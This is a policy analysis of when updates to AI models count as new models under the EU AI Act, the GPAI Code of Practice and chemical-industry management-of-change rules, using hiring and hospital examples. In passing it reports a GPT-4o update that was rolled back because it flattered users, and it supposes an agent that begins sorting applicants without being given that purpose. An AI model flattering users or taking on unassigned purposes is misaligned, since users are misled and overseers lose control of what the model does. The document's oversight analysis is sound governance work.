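# When an updated AI model counts as a new model under law and safety frameworks

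## Management of change and the kinds of AI update

Developers keep changing AI models after release. They train a model further on new data, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools or replace it with a successor, and companies that build on the model make their own changes. Before release, the developer of a powerful model will usually have assessed what the model can do, what harm could follow and whether the safeguards suffice, but that assessment covers only the model as it was then. Laws and company policies therefore need some way to decide whether the assessment still holds after a change. A full reassessment after every small change would be unworkable, but without any reassessment, the original would soon describe a version no longer in use.

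An AI model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers called weights. An AI system is the product built around the model, with its prompts, tools, filters and interface. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o is one of the models that have run inside it. The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on the provider, who is whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under their own name. One product can therefore have two providers, one for the model and another for the system.

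### What an update can alter

Safety testing relies heavily on a model's weights staying fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and the deployed model learns nothing from its conversations with users. Evaluators can therefore test the same weights that customers will get. But the weights only partly determine how a product behaves, and several common kinds of update don't change them.

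| Kind of update | What changes | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, including fine-tuning | What the model has learned | Yes |
| New system prompt | The standing instructions that the product gives the model before each conversation | No |
| Added tools | What the model can reach and act on, such as web search or a code runner | No |
| More computing at run time | How long the model works on a problem before it answers | No |
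| Changed filters | Which requests and answers the product blocks | No |
| Swap of the underlying model | The whole model, beneath a product that may look the same | Yes, all of them |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows how much an AI product can change while its model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that none of them altered the weights. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long pauses made the interface look frozen. On 26 March, it shipped an efficiency measure meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again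 at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, and the quality of the model's code fell.

All three had passed Anthropic's own checks. The bug got past human and automated code review and several layers of software tests. The prompt line passed weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set after the complaints. The complaints concerned quality rather than safety, so the case is not direct evidence about dangerous behaviour. Still, a February test of the product would no longer have described it accurately by April, and coding skill is probably not the only thing that can change this way. The effort setting can also be raised as well as lowered.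 Anthropic notes that output generally improves the longer a model thinks, so an assessment at low effort may understate what the same weights can do at high effort.

Changing a product's tools or filters changes what the product can do. A model with web search or a code runner can carry out steps it could previously only describe, and a looser filter gives users access to abilities the model already had. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on which AI changes people need to know about, counts new risk controls and new alert thresholds among the changes that affect a high-risk system's legal compliance, even though a developer would normally make them for safety.

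Swapping the model replaces everything at once. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 in 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o without warning, and customers' workflows broke. It brought older models back within days (Thomson Reuters, 2025). Customers who build on another company's model may not hear of a change. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns that an upstream change can undermine a customer's earlier tests whether or not the developer gives the change a version number. It adds that organisations have no accepted practice for versioning.

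For *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, examined 143 updates in the changelogs of Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI from October 2023 to January 2025 and sorted them into eight types. It judged that 61.1% could raise systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm, through new features, greater capability or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The 61.1% figure may be too high, because it covers what updates could do in principle and the category is wide enough to include the launch of a Gemini app on iPhones. The count may also be too low, because changelogs omit updates that developers chose not to announce.

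### Management of change in chemical plants

Chemical engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under a procedure called management of change, a plant reviews and authorises a proposed modification before anyone makes it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Management of Change* says the aim is to prevent changes from introducing new hazards by accident or raising existing risks without anyone knowing.

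The primary legal text in the United States is a workplace-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in February 1992 as *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. It applies to plants that hold dangerous substances above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Paragraph (l) of the current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process.

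The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". An employer can replace a worn valve without review if the new one meets the same specification, but a valve in a different alloy needs review if the specification names the alloy. Nonbinding guidance attached to the rule lists revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms among the equipment changes that need review, so management of change already covers software. Under the same guidance, running the plant outside its written limits for pressure, temperature or flow also needs review, even if no equipment changes.

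Before any change, the procedures must address the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, the time it needs and the authorisation it requires. The rule lets the employer decide who authorises a change. The guidance suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a formal hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Paragraph (l) does not require a regulator to approve individual changes. The employer must inform and train the affected workers before the altered process starts up, and must update the plant's safety information and operating procedures. If a modification is big enough to alter that safety information, a separate review before start-up must confirm that these steps are complete.

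The usual illustration is the 1974 explosion at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, in the north of England. In March of that year, staff found a crack in one of a row of six reactors, removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary bypass pipe so that production could continue. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, by the British safety regulator HSE, reports that the plant made only limited calculations for the bypass, none for its dog-leg shape or flexible joints, and no drawing. On 1 June the pipe ruptured, the escaping vapour exploded and 28 workers died. *Safety under scrutiny*, by Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, reports that the official inquiry considered the failure of the pipe itself the most likely immediate cause. HSE says a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture. In either case, the plant had installed the bypass without fully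 assessing it.

A written procedure doesn't guarantee a good review. Plants still commonly have problems with their procedures, as the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes in its December 2025 guidance, *Management of Change (MoC)*.

### Who has applied it to AI

Few writers have applied management of change to AI updates by name. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, applies several refinery concepts to AI but leaves out management of change. The concepts it does apply include the hidden failure, which is a fault that goes unnoticed until an emergency, like a flat spare tyre.

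Other writers borrow from related fields. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, draws on IT departments' change management and wants companies to be able to trace each output to a model version and its training data. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* draws on the practice of laboratories that must validate their equipment. It lists retraining, significant changes to input data and performance drift beyond a set threshold as common triggers for revalidation. It also recommends predetermined change control plans, which come from US medical regulation and let the regulator approve a range of future changes in advance.

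The Future Society comes closest in substance, though it doesn't use the term. It points out that significant changes to aircraft, bridges and medical devices lead to rigorous testing, and asks why general-purpose AI models should be different. It proposes a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features or take a model to new platforms, and a simplified assessment or none for minor performance improvements. It also says policy should encourage updates that improve safety. It concedes that the hard part is defining and measuring changes so that a jump in capability isn't treated as routine. The Claude Code episode suggests that this is even harder than the article implies, because a one-line prompt edit and a caching fix would both have looked minor.

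The legal question of whether an update creates a new model is separate from the risk question of whether it needs a new assessment. The legal answer can determine which duties apply, from what date, and whether a company that altered someone else's model has become a provider itself. The two answers can differ. Anthropic's three changes produced no new model in any ordinary sense, yet they altered behaviour enough for the company to tighten its testing. Conversely, a firm might fine-tune a model to write in its house style and sell the result under its own name, which could raise the question of who the provider is while hardly changing the risk. The chemical rule largely avoids the problem, since a modified plant goes through review whether or not anybody would call it a new plant.

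### Four questions for any set of rules

The chemical rule suggests four questions about the AI rules: which changes count and against what baseline, who decides, whether review must come before the change, and whether anyone adds up the small changes.

In a plant, the baseline is the design specification, and an engineer can check a replacement valve against it. Developers have no comparable specification for everything a language model will do, so "replacement in kind" has no ready equivalent, and a rule for AI must instead use computing power, test scores, a stated purpose or the provider's own forecast of future changes. The AI Act's test for high-risk systems, "substantial modification", uses the last two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes comparing the new configuration with the previous one, and it treats retraining, new tools and new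 supporting software as changes that can invalidate old evidence. For robots and other AI with a physical body, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) covers a wider range of changes, including new users, new tasks and network changes. It proposes targeted tests for minor changes and perhaps a renewed evaluation where the machine's physical authority or core behaviour changes. It also warns against deploying an update just because average benchmark scores went up.

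Who classifies a change matters because the person best placed to call it minor often wants to ship it. For complex changes, the chemical guidance counters this conflict of interest by bringing in the safety department. With AI, the company responsible for a product may not control the model inside it, a problem that plants seldom face. According to Lab Manager, the laboratory remains responsible for revalidation even when the vendor decides when to update and what to change.

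The chemical rule is strict about timing. There is a fair argument that rules for software needn't be, because a developer can release a change to a few users, watch the results, and reverse it, and because real use exposes faults that tests miss. Anthropic withdrew its prompt line after four days, and OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update of GPT-4o because it flattered users. But the lower effort setting stayed in place for over a month, partly because early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Rolling back an update also doesn't undo harm already done. Anthropic has since promised a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, with trial periods and gradual release for any change that might make the model less intelligent. These measures are close to management of change, though their purpose is to maintain quality.

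Small changes are the hardest to police because each may pass review even if their combined effect might not. The Future Society found that updated models scored on average 10.2% higher than their initial releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. Anthropic's prompt line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The chemical rule addresses this problem by requiring a team to update the plant's whole hazard analysis at least every five years and confirm that it matches the current process. The guidance also calls for time limits on temporary changes, because these tend to become permanent. Five years would span several generations of AI models, so an equivalent for AI would need a much shorter interval, or a continuous comparison with the last fully assessed version.

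## The EU rule for high-risk systems: substantial modification

The AI Act has an explicit rule on changes to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. That assessment is the baseline for judging later changes.

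Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it occurs after the provider has put the system on the market or into service, was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. That purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, not just a general field such as hiring, as the provider describes them in its instructions, technical documents and sales material.

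A high-risk AI system that is substantially modified counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), so the same test decides both whether the system is legally new and whether it must be assessed again. If a customer or another third party made the change, Article 25 makes that party the provider of that particular system in place of the original company.

A new provider may know little about how the system works. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, therefore lists what the original provider must supply where relevant: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An original provider that fails to cooperate can be fined. It has no duty to cooperate if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk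 one.

Among systems with the listed purposes, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own product and is the first to judge whether a later change is substantial, although national authorities can enforce the rules afterwards.

### A test from product law

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product-safety law, as *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to, but the paper gives only Schnurr's views.

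The Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new if it meets three conditions: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that was not foreseen in the first risk assessment; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen; and someone supplies the product or puts it into service. A parallel test covers software. Updates and repairs count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A company need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, so a second assessment can be much smaller than the first.

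The AI Act's definition lacks the condition about hazard and risk, so it is enough that compliance "is affected". According to CERRE, the definition is neutral about the direction of the effect and might even cover a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class. Read literally, it could also cover retraining that makes a hiring tool fairer to older applicants. Covering such changes might discourage safety improvements, although well-meant changes can also go wrong.

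### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. CERRE reads the rule as also requiring the system to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might plan to retrain it every quarter and commit to keeping its error rates for each demographic group within a stated range.

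Providers can therefore choose how many future changes to foresee in the first assessment. A broad assessment requires more testing and documentation at the start, but it leaves the provider and its customers free to make many changes later. A narrow one is cheaper, but it may not cover an ordinary extension of the product. A customer that makes an extension outside the assessment becomes the provider and has to pay for a new one. CERRE calls this choice strategic because it distributes the burden of reassessment among companies before any modification is made.

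Providers may write vague forecasts to exempt as many changes as possible. US medical device regulation guards against this by requiring a regulator to approve predetermined change control plans, but the provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan. The need to show that the system will still comply after each planned change should restrain the provider. How much detail the authorities will demand is still unknown.

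### Five changes to a hiring tool

CERRE illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor assessed the system for ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's human resources department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records, types of data the vendor never used in training or validation. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends who would fit the job. Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of a high-risk system, though it probably never thought of itself as an AI developer.

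The paper leaves open a variation in which the retailer adds no data or features but uses the tool for every job it advertises. The purpose is still recruitment, and the Act doesn't say how far a provider or customer can broaden a purpose within one listed use. Its wording about context and conditions of use suggests that an assessment for entry-level jobs doesn't cover ranking applicants for a senior management post. If the vendor had written only "job applicants" in its documents, that use would probably have been covered.

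Even when the department routinely retrains the model on the same kind of data, using the latest twelve months of applications, accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Someone has to measure the shift to determine whether it affects compliance. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits, the results can be compared with those limits. Otherwise, even scheduled retraining could count as a substantial modification.

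The department might instead use controls supplied by the vendor to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code or training data. The controls are some evidence that the vendor foresaw adjustments, but little evidence that it assessed every combination of settings. A vendor could remove this doubt by restricting the controls to the range it tested.

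In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. CERRE says that whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. A vendor can plan to adopt newer models but can't test them before they exist, so a credible plan would probably have to specify the tests that any replacement must pass.

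Vendors often try out such a change by sending some users to the new version. A substantially modified system counts as new, so it should be assessed before it goes on the market, but a live trial could be either research on the new version or deployment of it. The Act exempts research and testing before marketing, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such tests for high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. This process is much stricter than the gradual releases that Anthropic uses for Claude Code, and it could make a small trial of a hiring tool expensive.

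### One update, four hospital systems

A second example in the CERRE paper shows how an update to one system can alter risk in others. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Before surgery, the first scores a patient's risk of death or major complications. The second uses that score when it suggests anaesthetic doses. The third monitors patients on the ward and uses the same score to set its alarm thresholds, which are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk patients so that staff don't face constant alarms. The fourth uses the ward monitor's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

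The first vendor recalibrates its system on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan written in advance covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now corresponds to a different level of actual risk, and the anaesthesia and ward systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. If a patient moves from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, for instance, the ward monitor will raise an alarm only after a greater deterioration, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

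The Act's test applies to each system separately, and in this case it may be that none of the four has changed substantially. A chemical plant has one employer to review changes across the whole process. The hospital is the nearest equivalent, but it may not know that the first vendor has changed anything. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications. Article 25 does require component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and help the provider needs, and these agreements could include notice of updates. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, which might reveal the problem, though perhaps only after patients had been exposed to it.

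### General-purpose systems have no baseline

Products such as ChatGPT usually reach the market without a high-risk purpose and so without a conformity assessment. There is then no assessed state with which to compare a change. A different part of Article 25 applies: whoever alters the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. A company that builds a tool on a general-purpose assistant to filter and rank CVs meets this test even if it changes nothing technical in the assistant. (Companies that alter the general-purpose model itself face a separate test, based on training compute.)

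The outcome is less clear when nobody builds a dedicated tool. In one case CERRE describes, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and human resources staff use it to summarise CVs. Some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically, though they still rank the candidates themselves. At some point the assistant is helping to select people for jobs, although the company never decided to deploy it for that. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems, while a high one would leave a real influence on hiring outside the rules.

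AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, make this worse. An agent with access to a company's records might start sorting applicants as a step towards a broader goal, even though nobody gave it that purpose. The Act's test depends on a person or company modifying the purpose, so CERRE considers it poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour. CERRE asks the Commission's AI Office to clarify who would be responsible.

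### Proposals and missing guidelines

For systems that do have a baseline, CERRE proposes criteria based on new or greater risks and on significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. It would also sort changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the human oversight arrangements, and list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. EU guidance on medical-device software already combines such examples with a flowchart. Lists would help with common cases, but retraining, as in the hiring tool example, could reasonably appear on either list, depending on how it changes the results.

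Article 3(23) refers to "a change", so a provider could judge twenty small updates one at a time and find none substantial. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification. This resembles the hazard analysis that chemical plants repeat every five years, though the paper sets no interval. The paper warns that the check would add to the compliance burden, and that reading "substantial" too broadly could discourage companies from improving their systems. Its corporate supporters have an interest in that warning, but it is fair, since a provider that faces a full round of paperwork for each bias correction may make fewer corrections.

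The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial model. It sets security requirements for digital products, from baby monitors to computer programs, and defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission announced non-binding guidance that explains the term and includes 67 examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to CERRE, the earlier draft treated a software update as substantial if it introduced new or increased risks that the original risk assessment had not anticipated. Relevant factors included new ways to attack the product and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* adds that, under the draft, whoever made or commissioned a substantial modification became the product's manufacturer.

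The method would transfer to AI better than the factors. A security engineer can often see from an update's design that it opens a new route for attackers, but only tests can show how retraining affects the rejection rate for women. Guidance for AI would therefore need to specify which tests to run and how large a difference matters, as well as which kinds of change to look for.

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline, and none had appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

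### Dates and systems already on the market

The high-risk rules, including those on modification, do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. Systems that conform to these standards are presumed to comply with the rules. Without the standards, providers have a harder time telling whether a change has affected compliance.

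Article 111(2) sets a separate test for systems that reach the market before the relevant date. The Act will apply to them only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". According to a recital, a passage that helps to interpret the law, the exemption covers a type and model of system rather than individual copies. For example, a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool after the relevant date without a conformity assessment. If the vendor later changes the design significantly, it must comply in full.

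Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of which changes its provider foresaw. The vendor and the authorities would then have to compare the updated system with its earlier design, and the authorities would find it hard to contradict a vendor that kept poor records of that design. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, including useful ones. It suits machines whose design is fixed when they leave the factory better than online services that change every month.

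Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design never changes.

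## General-purpose models in the EU: new providers and new assessments

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language model inside ChatGPT. Their providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

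A recital of the EU's AI Act says that companies may modify general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which contain one rule for the original provider and another for downstream modifiers, which are companies that change a model someone else developed. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

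### The original provider still has the same model

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, in which the developer uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Any later changes the provider makes, whether before or after release, are part of the same lifecycle and do not create a new model. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers compress models, merge the weights of several models, and train small models to imitate large ones (distillation), which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

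The rule sets no upper limit on the amount of later training. A provider could use more compute for later training than for the pre-training run and still have the same model. It is less clear whether a second large pre-training run that starts from the old weights would create a new model.

Even when an update doesn't create a new model, the provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

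The lifecycle rule affects deadlines. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission, the later date covers these models throughout their lifecycle, so updating a model doesn't bring its deadline forward. A provider that released a model in June 2025 and retrained it heavily a year later still has until August 2027, while a competitor that released an equally capable model from a new pre-training run in June 2026 had to comply at once. Older high-risk systems, by contrast, lose their exemption after a significant change in design.

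### When a downstream modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of a significant change.

Suppose a developer used 3×10^25 FLOP to train a model with systemic risk, and another company uses 6×10^24 FLOP to modify it. The modification takes 20% of the original compute, which is below the threshold of one third (10^25 FLOP), so the company doesn't become a provider.

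But the developer may never have disclosed its compute. If the modifier has no reasonable way to know or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The same work now exceeds the threshold, and the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. (For other general-purpose models, the substitute is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose.)

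The modifier's legal status can therefore depend on what the original developer chooses to publish. A modifier in this position has good reason to produce an estimate, and the Commission accepts any method that the company judges accurate to within 30%. That margin can change the result. If the original training used 30% less compute than estimated and the modification used 30% more, an estimated share of 20% would actually be 37%.

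The Commission had first proposed fixed thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the draft of April 2025 set the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk at about 3×10^24 FLOP, whatever the size of the original. It also applied a test to the original provider, whose own changes would have created a distinct model above about 3×10^21 FLOP. The modification in the example would have had very different consequences under the two texts:

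| Who spends 6×10^24 FLOP on the change | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | Distinct model | Same model |
| Downstream modifier that knows the original's compute | New provider | Not a new provider |
| Downstream modifier that can't know or estimate it | New provider | New provider |

The final version is much more lenient towards companies that modify very large models. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier could use 3×10^25 FLOP without passing the threshold, although a model trained from scratch with that much compute would count as having systemic risk.

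The draft also covered modifications that raise a smaller model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines have no separate test for this. If a company adds 2×10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9×10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the modification uses only 22% of the original compute, so the company apparently doesn't become a provider. The guidelines also don't explain whether a company that modifies the same model twice, using 20% of the original compute each time, must add the two together.

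A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties if the original was a general-purpose model without systemic risk. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used for the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security. The Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't mention this, so a company that read only the FAQ might think it only had to document the modification.

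### Is training compute the right test?

The best argument for the compute test is that companies can apply it themselves, often before they start work. The Commission expects it to spare the vast majority of developers who build on existing models, and acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet it. The Commission also defends setting the threshold as a share of the original compute instead of a fixed amount. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data. Dividing the modifier's compute by the original developer's cancels out model size, so the threshold is in effect more than a third as much training data as the original developer used.

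The test is weak because the content of the data can matter more than the amount. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from 4chan, creating a much riskier chatbot. They argue that if only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the result, because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning. The compute threshold could leave the same gap, since this kind of fine-tuning would probably take far less than a third of the original compute. Adding tools or letting the model work longer on each problem takes no training compute.

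Discussing the draft threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model, Hacker and Holweg call compute thresholds crude but no cruder than the alternatives, and value the clear line they give companies. For modifications, they propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the change introduces or amplifies risks. This test would cover the hate-speech chatbot, but it would be somewhat less predictable than a compute threshold alone, because a company would have to examine the risks of a modification to find out whether it had a legal duty to assess them.

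In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed, either by comparing its abilities before and after the modification or by comparing its answers to individual questions. Compute, data and the method of fine-tuning would serve as proxies that are easier to measure, once experiments had shown how well they predict changes in behaviour. The researchers set no threshold and say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to reliably predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model. If they are right, a compute threshold can't guarantee that a modification below it is harmless.

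The one-third threshold is only an indicator. The underlying standard is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could decide that a dangerous modification had created a new provider even if it used little compute. The Commission's FAQ gives companies little warning of this, because it describes the threshold as if it were the whole test.

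Below the threshold, it is uncertain who is responsible. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. This is awkward because, as Hacker and Holweg point out, the original provider often won't know about the fine-tuning. On Orrick's reading, a firm that sells a lightly fine-tuned model as its own could become a provider even if it used hardly any compute. By contrast, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a firm that sells a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the AI system, but modest fine-tuning doesn't make it the provider of the model inside.

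### When the Code of Practice requires a new assessment

The AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risk continuously but doesn't specify which updates need a full reassessment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The relevant part, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk.

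Before releasing such a model, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must explain why the systemic risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification.

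The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The first is that one of the listed conditions has occurred. The second is that the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools and other resources have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing at run time. The third is that its use, or the products that contain it, have changed materially. The fourth is a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. The fifth is that new developments, such as better testing methods, suggest the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

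These triggers cover much more than training compute, and some can apply even when the model hasn't changed. A new system prompt that materially changed the model's tendencies would fall under the second example, although the triggers don't mention system prompts by name. A signatory must also include the system prompt in its Model Report.

The timing rule closely resembles management of change. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available on the market. For other triggers, such as an incident, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The strict deadline apparently doesn't cover changes that the signatory uses only internally, although the Code's wider risk assessment duties do cover internal use.

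A full assessment has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Signatories can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate, which should make many reassessments much quicker than the first. New evaluations could still delay a release, since at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them under the Code.

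The signatory decides whether a change is material and approves its own report. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay. A change can therefore reach users before the AI Office has read the full assessment.

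In the earlier example, the duties depend on who modifies the model. If the original provider had signed the Code and spent 6×10^24 FLOP on further training, the model would still count as the same one, but the provider would need to complete a new assessment before release if the model's capabilities changed materially. If a downstream company that knew the original's compute did the same work, the one-third test wouldn't make it a provider, so it would have no duty to assess systemic risk. The original provider might have to update its report, but only if it learned of the modification.

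### Versions and "similarly safe" models

The Code's glossary treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. When a signatory assesses the model's systemic risk, it must consider all the versions that together create that risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. When the Code compares models, however, "model" means a single version, so a company can apparently compare a new version with an older version of the same model.

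Appendix 2 of the Code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which is compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have its Model Report. The signatory also needs enough information about the reference model and no other reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

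The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. On quick benchmarks of general ability and abilities relevant to that risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, or other reason, that suggests a material increase in risk.

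A model that passes can avoid some of the more demanding requirements, including review by independent evaluators and publication of a summary of its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### Could minor increases add up?

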